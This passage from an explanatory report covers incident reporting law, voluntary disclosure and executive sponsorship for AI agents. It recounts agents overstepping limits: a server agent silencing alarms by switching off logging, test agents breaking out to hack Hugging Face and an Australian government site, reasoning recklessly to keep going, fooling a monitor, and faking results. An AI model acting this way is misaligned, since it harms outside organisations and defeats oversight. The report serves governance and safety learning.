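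Reports under CIRCIA will be confidential, unlike SEC filings, according to National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Sheriffs Continue to Multiply and Crack Down*. Companies can already report to CISA voluntarily and ask for legal protection against disclosure. In November 2026 the agency introduced a more detailed form, which asks whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, according to Mascellino. None of these categories fits a company's own AI agent well. "Insider threat" comes closest, but the term normally refers to employees and contractors.

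### Telling European authorities

DORA's reporting duty is the most likely of those here to apply to the bank. DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025, so it binds the Frankfurt subsidiary. The event was unplanned, weakened the security of the subsidiary's systems, and left a gap in data that the security team needed. The subsidiary therefore almost certainly has to record the event as an incident and classify it, whether or not it must also report it.

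The bank has to report the incident only if the incident is "major". Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2024, a major incident must affect critical services, which these payment servers probably support. It must also either involve successful malicious access that could lead to data loss or meet at least two other thresholds. The bank knows of no intruder, so it has to check the other thresholds.

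| Threshold | The missing logs |
|---|---|
| More than 10% of the service's clients affected, or more than 100,000 | Not met, since payments ran normally |
| Lasts over 24 hours, or over two hours' downtime for a computer service that supports a critical function | Met if logging counts as such a service |
| Costs above €100,000 | Depends on the investigation |
| Effects in at least two EU countries | Depends on which branches and clients the event affected |
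| Harm to data that impairs business aims or the ability to meet regulatory requirements | Arguable, because banks must monitor their systems |
| Damage to reputation | Not met unless the event becomes public or regulators react |

The cost threshold is low for a large bank. It is €100,000, or €25 for each of the 4,000 machines, and outside forensic and legal help counts toward it. The downtime threshold is more debatable. The rules count time when a service is unavailable to internal users, and the security team had no new logs for six hours. The subsidiary could argue that logging is a feature of the servers and that the actual service is payments, which never stopped. If that argument fails and the subsidiary hires a forensic firm, it passes both thresholds and has a major incident, even with no attacker or lost data.

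A cautious bank would probably report. If the subsidiary classed the incident as major at noon on Monday, it would have to notify BaFin, the German financial supervisor, by 4 p.m. that day. If it was still undecided, it would have to aim to notify BaFin by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, 24 hours after the analyst noticed the gap. A bank that classes an incident as major after the first 24 hours has four hours from that decision to notify. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report is normally due within a month of the intermediate one. The bank remains responsible for reporting even if a supplier runs the agent.

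NIS2 covers banking, but the bank doesn't have to report twice, because DORA's reporting rules replace NIS2's for financial firms. For an electricity company with the same agent, NIS2 would be the main law to check. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or is "capable of causing", severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people. Losing the logs on office laptops would be unlikely to qualify. But if the agent had turned off logging on the systems that control the grid, the company would have to consider what an intruder could have done undetected, even if no one had broken in.

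NIS2 is a directive, so companies follow the national laws that put it into effect. Governments had until October 2024 to pass them, but many were late, including Germany, whose law took effect in December 2025. A company operating in several EU countries has to check each country's law for details such as where to send its report.

Under the GDPR, the bank has to notify only if there was a personal data breach, meaning a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or exposure of personal data. Logs often contain personal data, such as the names of staff who signed in, but switching off logging isn't a breach by itself because records that were never made can't be lost. If the agent had also deleted last month's logs, personal data would have been lost, though probably with little risk to anyone. The bank would then have to document the loss but wouldn't have to notify the authority.

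Disclosure is harder to judge when somebody may have read customer records during the six hours and no logs exist to show it. European data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation first, and the bank would have to rely on other records for it, such as network traffic and the database's own history. If on Tuesday the bank finds an unexplained download of customer files at four on Monday morning, it has 72 hours from when it becomes reasonably certain of a breach to notify the regulator. If the risk to customers is high, it must tell them as well.

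In November 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing this duty. Organisations would notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, within 96 hours instead of 72, and would use a single EU portal for reports under several laws. The existing rules apply until a change becomes law. The proposal would spare the bank from reporting minor breaches, but it would make little difference if someone had copied its customer files.

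### Laws written for AI

Of the laws discussed here, only the EU's AI Act requires reports of AI incidents and can apply to companies well beyond the developers of the largest models. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. The provider generally has 15 days after learning of the incident, but ten for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer, the organisation using the system, must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities if it identifies a serious incident.

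The bank's agent almost certainly falls outside these rules because it isn't high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes choosing job applicants, judging whether people qualify for credit and running safety components of critical infrastructure. The Act's introductory text excludes components meant solely for cyber security from the infrastructure category. An agent that manages servers does none of these things, though the bank may well use another AI system that is high-risk, such as one that scores loan applications.

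Six hours of missing logs also isn't a serious incident under the Act. A serious incident must involve death or serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, grave disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This conclusion holds whenever the high-risk rules take effect. The original Act set most of them for August 2026, and the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. The Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but this duty doesn't apply to the bank because it only uses such a model.

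California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to people and companies that train frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bank could buy access to such a model, or adjust one for its own use, without becoming a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power the company itself uses in training.

The events that developers must report are also much more serious than a gap in a customer's logs. They include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their own controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the closest match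 to what the bank's agent did, but the agent switched off the bank's monitoring, not the developer's, and apparently deceived nobody. If the same agent had done this inside an AI laboratory and hidden it, the incident might be reportable under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and after later amendments it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. A bank with revenue above the threshold would still have no duty under the Act, because it doesn't develop frontier models.

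Neither state law therefore gives the public information about ordinary companies' agents. The developer may not hear about the bank's incident unless the bank tells it, and even then the incident is far below the threshold at which the developer must report to the state.

### What companies have reported so far

The best-known report to a regulator about an AI agent concerns an attacker's agent. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) announced the first notification it had received of a personal data breach carried out through an AI agent. According to its *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, a third party used the agent, which ran on a well-known language model. The agency did not name the model or the breached organisation.

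The agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. Once inside, it looked for flaws in the application by itself and found some that let it alter personal data and open invoices. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) reported the case to English-speaking readers.

The account comes from the victim's notification, which the agency had not yet analysed. The agency warned that one notification doesn't establish a trend, and that the attacker's use of a model doesn't mean anyone had compromised the model or its provider. For a company worried about its own agents, the case shows only that a breach involving an agent can reach a regulator through the ordinary GDPR process. The organisation had to notify because of what happened to personal data, and would have had the same duty if a person had typed the commands.

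As of early December 2026, no filing under Item 1.05 appears to have named a company's own AI agent as the cause of an incident. This is based on web searches and law firms' published counts, not a reading of every filing. The counts don't sort incidents by whether an agent was involved, and the searches could have missed a filing that mentioned one in passing.

The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had reported an incident under Item 1.05 by the end of 2024. Only seven identified a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so in an amendment. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), the firm's count had reached 29 companies by May 2026, with another 50 filing voluntarily under a different item. An increase of three in almost seventeen months is surprisingly low, and the two counts may not include the same filings. A researcher could check this by reading all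 the mandatory filings, which would take a few days.

A company's disclosure of an incident may not show that an agent was involved. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to describe the material aspects of an incident and its effects, but does not separately require it to identify the technical cause. A company whose agent had exposed customer records could write that it had "identified unauthorized activity" on its systems, and investors would probably assume that a hacker was responsible.

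## What companies disclose voluntarily

Companies usually send legally required reports to regulators, who seldom publish them. The public therefore learns about agent incidents mainly from companies that choose to describe them. The fullest accounts come from two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, both reported that AI agents taking hacking tests had reached the internet and got into outside organisations' systems without permission.

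### Reasons to publish

Publishing can warn others who have the same problem. OpenAI (2026) gave its first account on 21 July, saying it was sharing early findings to help defenders understand what had happened. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Neither of the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They might never have found out if OpenAI had not published its account.

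A company may also publish because the incident will probably become public anyway. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and its investigators had found traces of OpenAI's network. OpenAI therefore had little chance of staying anonymous. Anthropic had more choice, but any of the affected organisations could have gone public once it had told them.

Openness can also help keep customers' trust. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, described two attacks on its own systems, neither of which appears to have exposed sensitive information. It called both near misses and thought it useful to show what such incidents look like. METR handles AI companies' confidential material, so it has an interest in showing that it deals with attacks honestly.

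Unlike most companies, AI developers have a further motive to disclose incidents, because the disclosures support positions they already hold and advertise how capable their models are. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and Anthropic has used its incidents to argue for a slower, coordinated pace of AI development.

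### Reasons to stay silent

A company that publishes details of an incident bears most of the downside, while other companies get most of the benefit. This may be one reason the two companies in the RSAC stories have not come forward.

Liability also deters companies from disclosing incidents, because plaintiffs and prosecutors can use a public report against them. Companies often have their lawyers hire the investigators, hoping to keep the findings out of court. In its full report, OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts hired to help its outside lawyers. This doesn't always work. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a consultant's report on a data breach, even though lawyers had commissioned it.

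Companies also worry about helping attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to wait until a weakness is fixed, but a weaker one for permanent silence. A retailer could report, without naming the servers or the product, that an agent's role let it switch off logging. After the repair, an attacker would gain little from that report.

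### Two timelines

The dates below come from the companies' own reports. Anthropic's column covers four separate incidents.

| Stage | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Main break-in from 11 to 13 July | One in January, the rest from April onwards |
| Detection | Alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 24 July for three cases, August for the fourth |
| Notice to those affected | Hugging Face on 20 July, some others later | 27 July for the first three, though one was hard to reach |
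| First publication | 21 July | 30 July |
| Full report | 26 August | 9 September |
| Outside investigation | METR and Redwood Research, published 26 August | METR, under way in September, apparently unpublished by early December |

Both companies disclosed problems soon after finding them. OpenAI published two days after its alert, and Anthropic published six days after finding its first three cases. Detection took longer. The main break-in at Hugging Face began eight days before OpenAI's alert, and Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for about seven months. Legal deadlines that run from discovery would not have made detection faster.

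OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating with each other and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing two days later. The leaders handling that incident did not realise how the agents were communicating, although the internal team had seen it in May.

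OpenAI's post of 21 July did not mention the earlier signals. It said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the July alert but could leave readers thinking that OpenAI had caught the problem at the first sign. The August report described the earlier signals and conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios reported this under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

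Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's August report left out the exact instructions the company gave the agents. She also found it less technical than the report Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier, which included code and evidence from its systems.

### How independent the outside investigation was

OpenAI invited two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how its agents had behaved. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of the investigation in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

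OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, and both sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, but the investigators could tell readers if it had removed something important. They reported one such removal, of information about how the main model was trained and used.

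The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, but could not run the main model themselves. The records were far too long to read in six days, so the investigators used AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data, and each time they revised their findings substantially.

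Outsiders have therefore checked much of OpenAI's account of what the agents did. OpenAI's account of its own monitoring and response matters more to a company hoping to learn from the incident, but it still depends mainly on OpenAI's word.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. After a serious incident, an ordinary company could similarly let an outside investigator see the confidential details and publish only the conclusions.

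### What Anthropic's first review missed

For its July review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,006 test runs in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR, which had not yet reported anything, staff found another set of runs with internet access that included the January incident. The July review had left out these runs, so even a perfect search of the original set would have missed the incident.

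Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but the reviewer was again one of Anthropic's own models. In separate tests, one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems missed the most worrying incident because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that the test was only a simulation.

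Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The agents had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and the agents wrote that they believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic concluded that the agents had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

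To test the earlier explanation, Anthropic reran the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own during its incident, and Anthropic cited this in July as grounds for cautious optimism, but that model continued its attack in most reruns.

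Anthropic has responded to criticism of the first report by saying that it wanted to disclose quickly. This is a fair defence, since waiting until September would have left other developers without a warning for six weeks. But corrections don't always replace the original version. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the September report and still described the cause much as Anthropic had in July, writing that the environment had misled the model, "and the model believed it". A company that publishes early should mark which parts are facts from its records and which are guesses about the cause.

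### The Australian government site

In another incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI notified the government 84 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a department's generic address. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public two weeks after that, following a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

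OpenAI replied that it had reviewed activity involving several Australian departments and found that its models "took actions we did not intend". Compton (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* that the company said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and that it had notified officials after discovering the activity. The government agreed that no personal information was involved. A week before Albanese spoke, OpenAI had announced a framework for tracking and disclosing unauthorised actions by its models.

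These press accounts don't give the date OpenAI discovered the breach, so it isn't clear for how much of the 84 days it was unaware and for how much it was deciding what to do. A company that reports a breach on 10 September has a monitoring problem if it discovered the breach on 8 September, and a more serious problem with its judgement if it knew in July.

Some of the delay came after the email. *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site* (Jones, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office heard from the agency responsible for the site by 15 September. The government was not confident that it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September. A named security contact and an immediate offer of a briefing might have saved most of those twelve days. Australian agencies had also failed to notice the break-in, and a government inquiry will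 examine why.

The inquiry will also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The Queenslander's *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reported that a few days later Albanese cited further hacks of government websites by AI agents as evidence that the world needs common standards.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The disclosures also drew the attention of European regulators. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, according to Reuters.

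Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover this kind of testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The argument is strongest for the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, because OpenAI built it for internal research and never intended to release it. It is weaker for any model that customers could already use at the time of the test.

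The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did end up on real systems. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended use, which doesn't fit an agent that accidentally gets out of a test very well. Even if the lawyers are right, the exclusion removes only the AI Act's duties, so laws on computer crime and personal data still apply. A company running an agent in its daily operations also could not call that research.

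A cautious lawyer might conclude from these inquiries that publishing invites investigation, and advise against it. Silence would have been risky for OpenAI because Hugging Face already had evidence linking the company to the break-in. The case for silence is stronger when a company's agent has harmed nobody outside it.

### Whether these cases carry over to other companies

The agents in these incidents had instructions to hack something, and they ran without some of the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of its main incidents, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two of them. An ordinary company that uses a released agent to manage servers is therefore much less likely to see it attack a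 third party.

Safeguards that look for signs of an attack or a dangerous action may not make the agent much less likely to switch off logging, because a change made with valid permissions can look like routine administration. The companies' tests don't measure that risk.

Ordinary companies also have less to publish. Anthropic could search millions of records because it had kept them, while many companies can't reliably trace what their agents did last month. Most incidents inside a company have no outside victim who needs a warning or might make the incident public. The AI developers' openness is therefore weak evidence that a bank or retailer would be as open.

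The organisational failures are much more relevant to other companies. One OpenAI team saw a warning sign that another team needed, and on-call staff judged an alert without knowing its significance. Anthropic's incidents all took place in test environments that one supplier had built, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet connection open. Any company that buys agents or has a supplier run them could make these mistakes. Its contracts should specify who checks the agent's limits, who tells affected outsiders and who may publish.

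### Databases and sharing groups

A company that doesn't want to publish its own report can still share what it learned through several channels, though most were not designed for this purpose.

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Anyone can submit a report, usually by linking to a news story, and editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports about the same event. The database lists the Hugging Face case as number 1604, with twelve linked reports and a named editor. One of those reports is OpenAI's own statement, marked as a response. The entry labels the companies' roles as "alleged" because the editors collect public claims and do not investigate them.

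The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. Software gathers news stories and an AI model classifies and summarises them, so the result depends on what journalists wrote and when the software collected it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists three affected organisations because the entry dates from about a week before Anthropic disclosed its fourth case.

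MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, opened a channel called AI Incident Sharing in 2024. Organisations can submit incidents through a form, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with a trusted group of members. Many industries also have sharing groups, such as FS-ISAC for financial companies. Members send warnings to the group's analysts and use standard labels to show who may see each one, from named recipients only to the general public.

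| Channel | Who submits | What is checked | Can a report be confidential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Editors check that it fits the database's definition | No, entries are public |
| OECD monitor | Mostly nobody, since software collects news | An AI model classifies the stories | No |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations with an incident to report | MITRE reviews and anonymises submissions | Yes |
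| Industry sharing groups | Member companies | Varies by group | Yes, within the limits the sender sets |

None of these channels appears to publish a count of incidents caused by a company's own agent. The closest figure comes from METR, which has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's count is not limited to changes in security settings, and it doesn't measure how often such incidents occur at companies that don't disclose them.

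The two public databases include only what someone has already made public, so they miss incidents that companies keep to themselves. The confidential channels could collect those incidents, but their members mostly expect to trade information about attackers. A company that reports its own agent's mistake has to admit that it gave the agent too much access, whereas it looks like a victim when it reports a criminal's new technique.

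### How aviation collects near misses

US aviation has had a partial answer to a similar problem since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the people who report and can punish them, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA's analysts read the reports, sometimes phone the sender for details, and remove anything that would identify the sender before adding the report to a public database. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it. The system has received more than two million reports.

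The FAA will generally not fine pilots or suspend their licences for breaking a rule unintentionally if they file a report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it.

MITRE's channel has some of these features, including a neutral recipient and anonymised reports. But MITRE can't stop shareholders or customers from suing, or promise that a regulator will waive a penalty. A law could give companies limited protection for prompt reports of agent near misses, but it would have to prevent them from reporting a serious breach only through such a channel.

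Companies are also harder to anonymize than pilots. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft on the same routes, but a report about a Fortune 50 chief executive's assistant can only be about one of fifty companies. To be useful without identifying the company, a report would have to describe the agent's permissions and the missing approval but leave out the industry, the company's size and perhaps the product.

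Aviation treats accidents differently from near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents with legal powers to demand evidence, and it writes its own conclusions. METR and Redwood had no such powers, lacked full control over their text, and could study only the dates OpenAI chose. METR has since urged AI companies to track agent incidents systematically and to let independent researchers, with access to the models and their training data, lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

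A near-miss reporting system for agents would let companies learn from the details of each other's incidents. If five companies each reported that an agent had cleared an alarm by switching off the system behind it, a sixth could remove its own agent's permission to do that before the same thing happened. The reports would not show how common such incidents are, because reporting is voluntary and a rise may mean more mistakes or only more willingness to admit them.

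## What an executive sponsor is responsible for

The retailer whose agent switched off logging can take away its permission to do that, but the operations team may then have more night work. The agent's executive sponsor is responsible for deciding whether the extra work is worth it and, if so, finding the money.

Microsoft uses "sponsor" for a more junior role. Every agent identity in Entra must have a sponsor, whom Microsoft expects to be a business owner, product manager or team lead. The sponsor decides whether the agent is still needed, justifies its access, and judges during an incident whether its behaviour is expected. A large company might have hundreds of these sponsors below one executive, so a name in Entra's sponsor field doesn't mean that any senior executive has heard of the agent.

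### Decisions from launch to retirement

A sponsor begins by deciding what the agent is for and how to measure success. "Fewer disk alarms" would be a bad measure for the retailer, because the agent can meet it by silencing the alarms. "Fewer alarms, with full logs from every server" is harder to game. The budget has to cover supervision as well as the software licence, or nobody will read most of the agent's proposals.

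The sponsor also proposes how much risk is acceptable, in terms specific enough to check. For example, the agent may restart up to five servers without approval but may never leave a payment server without logging. The risk owner then accepts or refuses that risk for the company. One executive can hold both roles, but then the person who wants the benefit also decides whether the risk is acceptable.

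Sponsors should not grant access to security tools. They can explain why an agent needs to read firewall rules, but the people who run the firewall should decide whether to allow it. In Entra, sponsors request access and give the business reason, while a technical owner, usually a developer or IT administrator, manages the agent's settings and credentials. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group, suggests a similar split and warns that it tends to fail when a department connects its own AI tool directly to live systems, because this bypasses the identity team.

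When the agent has done well, the sponsor can propose giving it more autonomy. The CISO and the risk owner have to approve the change, because they accepted the risk of an agent with less autonomy.

Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. Microsoft's documentation used to list sponsors as able to both disable and enable agents. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to that documentation, shows a September correction under which a sponsor who disables an agent by mistake must ask an owner or administrator to re-enable it. This suits agents with access to security systems, because a careless restart can repeat an incident, which is worse than losing a few hours of work to a needless stop. A technical owner can still re-enable the agent alone, so a company that wants two people to agree on a restart has to add that rule itself.

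The sponsor's last decision is to retire the agent. Someone then has to remove its accounts and credentials and review the settings it leaves behind, such as a scanning exclusion that is no longer needed.

No single standard assigns all these decisions. The table shows one workable division.

| Decision | Executive sponsor | CISO | Risk owner | Technical owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and budget | Decides | Says what safeguards will cost | Consulted | Estimates the work |
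| Acceptable risk | Makes the case | Assesses it, can veto | Accepts or refuses in writing | Supplies test results |
| Access to security tooling | Justifies the need | Approves or refuses | Accepts any remaining risk | Sets up the narrowest access |
| More autonomy | Proposes | Can veto | Renews or withdraws acceptance | Supplies the agent's record |
| Emergency stop | Can order it | Can order it | Can order it | Carries it out, or acts first |
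| Restart after an incident | Must agree | Must agree | Accepts any remaining risk | Repairs and tests |
| Retirement | Decides | Confirms that access has ended | Closes the risk record | Removes accounts and credentials |

### Australia's named executive

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) advises each organisation to appoint a named executive to be accountable for the risks from attackers who use AI and from the organisation's own use of it. This one-sentence recommendation is the most direct official advice about executives, and it comes first in the list of immediate actions. The guide was published in July for government, critical infrastructure and large enterprises.

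According to the same list, the executive committee or the board should tolerate more short outages caused by rapid patching and less risk from internet-facing services that no vendor supports, and should provide enough staff and money to deal with AI risks. The directorate doesn't specify which executive to appoint, what powers they need, or whether they may also be in charge of AI adoption.

It makes sense for one executive to be responsible for both risks because reducing one can increase the other. Letting an agent patch servers without waiting for approval helps the company keep up with faster attacks, but it also makes the agent's mistakes more likely to reach those servers. If two executives split the risks, each could push to reduce their own and leave the other with the consequences.

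Where a company has a chief risk officer or chief operating officer with no AI adoption target, that person is probably a better sponsor than the CISO or the executive in charge of AI adoption. The CISO knows the most about attackers but would become accountable for agents they are also supposed to check. The executive in charge of adoption has an incentive to play down the agents' risks.

A named executive can answer for whether each agent has a sponsor and whether those sponsors do their jobs. The individual sponsors are still needed, because nobody could personally follow every agent in a company that runs thousands.

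The Australian government similarly told its public bodies in May 2026 to confirm executive accountability for cyber security risk, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. A month later the Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the federal government, called for a human to be accountable for an agent's behaviour and outcomes, even when the agent makes decisions by itself over many steps. Private companies face no penalty for not following the July recommendation.

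### What standards and financial regulators ask

In *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, the US standards agency NIST sets a broader expectation that executive leadership will take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Executive leadership could mean one person or a committee. An explanatory page, myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-2.3*, narrows the responsibility to a specific team and individual. NIST also wants companies to document their risk tolerance, plan how to retire AI systems safely, and involve independent assessors or internal experts who didn't build the system. NIST is revising the framework.

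ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI as a whole. It requires top management to set an AI policy, provide resources, assign responsibilities and review the results at planned intervals. Designated managers must also approve the risks that remain after safeguards. A company can hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance, whereas NIST's framework has no such certification. But a certificate shows that a company has a process for accepting risk, and the company could follow that process and still give an agent far too much access. Mindcore, an IT services company, reports criticism in 2026 that neither framework deals adequately with agents that act on their own.

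British financial rules have more force because they apply to individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, according to the software vendor Curvestone, the Financial Conduct Authority approves named people for senior jobs, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to stop the firm from breaking the rules. An agent's mistake therefore does not by itself make its sponsor liable.

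A case from before AI agents illustrates what "reasonable steps" can involve. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's failed computer migration in 2018. The regulator said he had not done enough to make sure TSB supervised the supplier doing the work. A sponsor who accepted a vendor's word that its agent was safe could face similar criticism.

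Critics say it is unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand, while the FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) found that the existing framework "remains sound", as quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May, and did not settle the disagreement with new rules.

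In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). A lawyer said in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that, a week after that criticism, the FCA reminded firms that their duties stay with the business and its senior managers when they use agents. The reminder makes clear who is responsible for an agent, but not how much checking is enough.

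International rules may follow. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, has consulted on 12 AI practices for senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

The British regime is the only one of these that can cost an executive money personally. It covers only financial firms and breaches of financial rules. The sponsor of a bank's server agent could also not hold a job that requires FCA approval, and a more senior person may then have to answer for the sponsor's decisions.

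### Why a strong sponsor helps

The main argument for a sponsor is that an executive has authority across departments. In the retailer's logging incident, several teams had repairs to make and none could order the others to act, but an executive above them could. CIO Dive similarly argues that the security team can't govern every decision alone when human resources, finance and legal teams all use agents.

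Safeguards also cost money that a security team may not control. Reviewing proposals, running drills and maintaining separate test systems all take staff. Cutting an agent's permissions may delay a project that another department is counting on. A sponsor who owns the project's budget can pay for the safeguards and accept the delay.

A sponsor also serves as a contact for incident responders. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* warns that without sponsors and owners, incident teams have no accountable contact for a compromised agent. An analyst working overnight may not know whether switching off an agent will stop deliveries, so the sponsor should know or have already written it down.

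### Where sponsorship fails

A sponsor's interests can differ from the company's. Suppose an agent has more access than it needs, with a 2% chance of causing a $10 million loss over the next year. The expected loss is $200,000. Fixing the permissions first would delay the launch by a month and cost the company $50,000, so the company should wait. But if the delay costs the sponsor a $100,000 bonus, and the sponsor will probably have changed jobs before anything goes wrong, the sponsor has good reason to launch.

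Janet Worthington, an analyst at Forrester, told CIO Dive that she sees clients give agents too much freedom in the name of productivity. Companies set goals that can encourage this, such as Amazon's target for AI tool use.

CISOs can have a milder form of the same conflict. According to Deloitte, many companies now judge them partly on how well they build security into AI projects and how much business value they enable. Those are sensible goals, but a CISO whose bonus depends on AI projects going ahead has a financial reason not to stop one.

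Rank can also weaken an approval gate, because an engineer might be reluctant to refuse a request from a chief executive's agent, such as the agent in George Kurtz's story.

A better-documented case of a senior person getting special treatment involved a chatbot rather than an agent. The acting director of CISA uploaded documents marked "For Official Use Only" to the public version of ChatGPT. According to Politico, which broke the story in January 2026, he had obtained special permission to use ChatGPT while it was blocked for other staff. Compare the Cloud reports that the agency's monitoring flagged the uploads within a week, but its policy had not prevented them.

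Ownership can also lapse without anyone noticing, because the system still lists a sponsor. When a sponsor leaves the company, Microsoft Entra passes their agents to their manager. Unless the company has set up alerts, nobody tells the manager, and the agents keep running with the same permissions, according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*.

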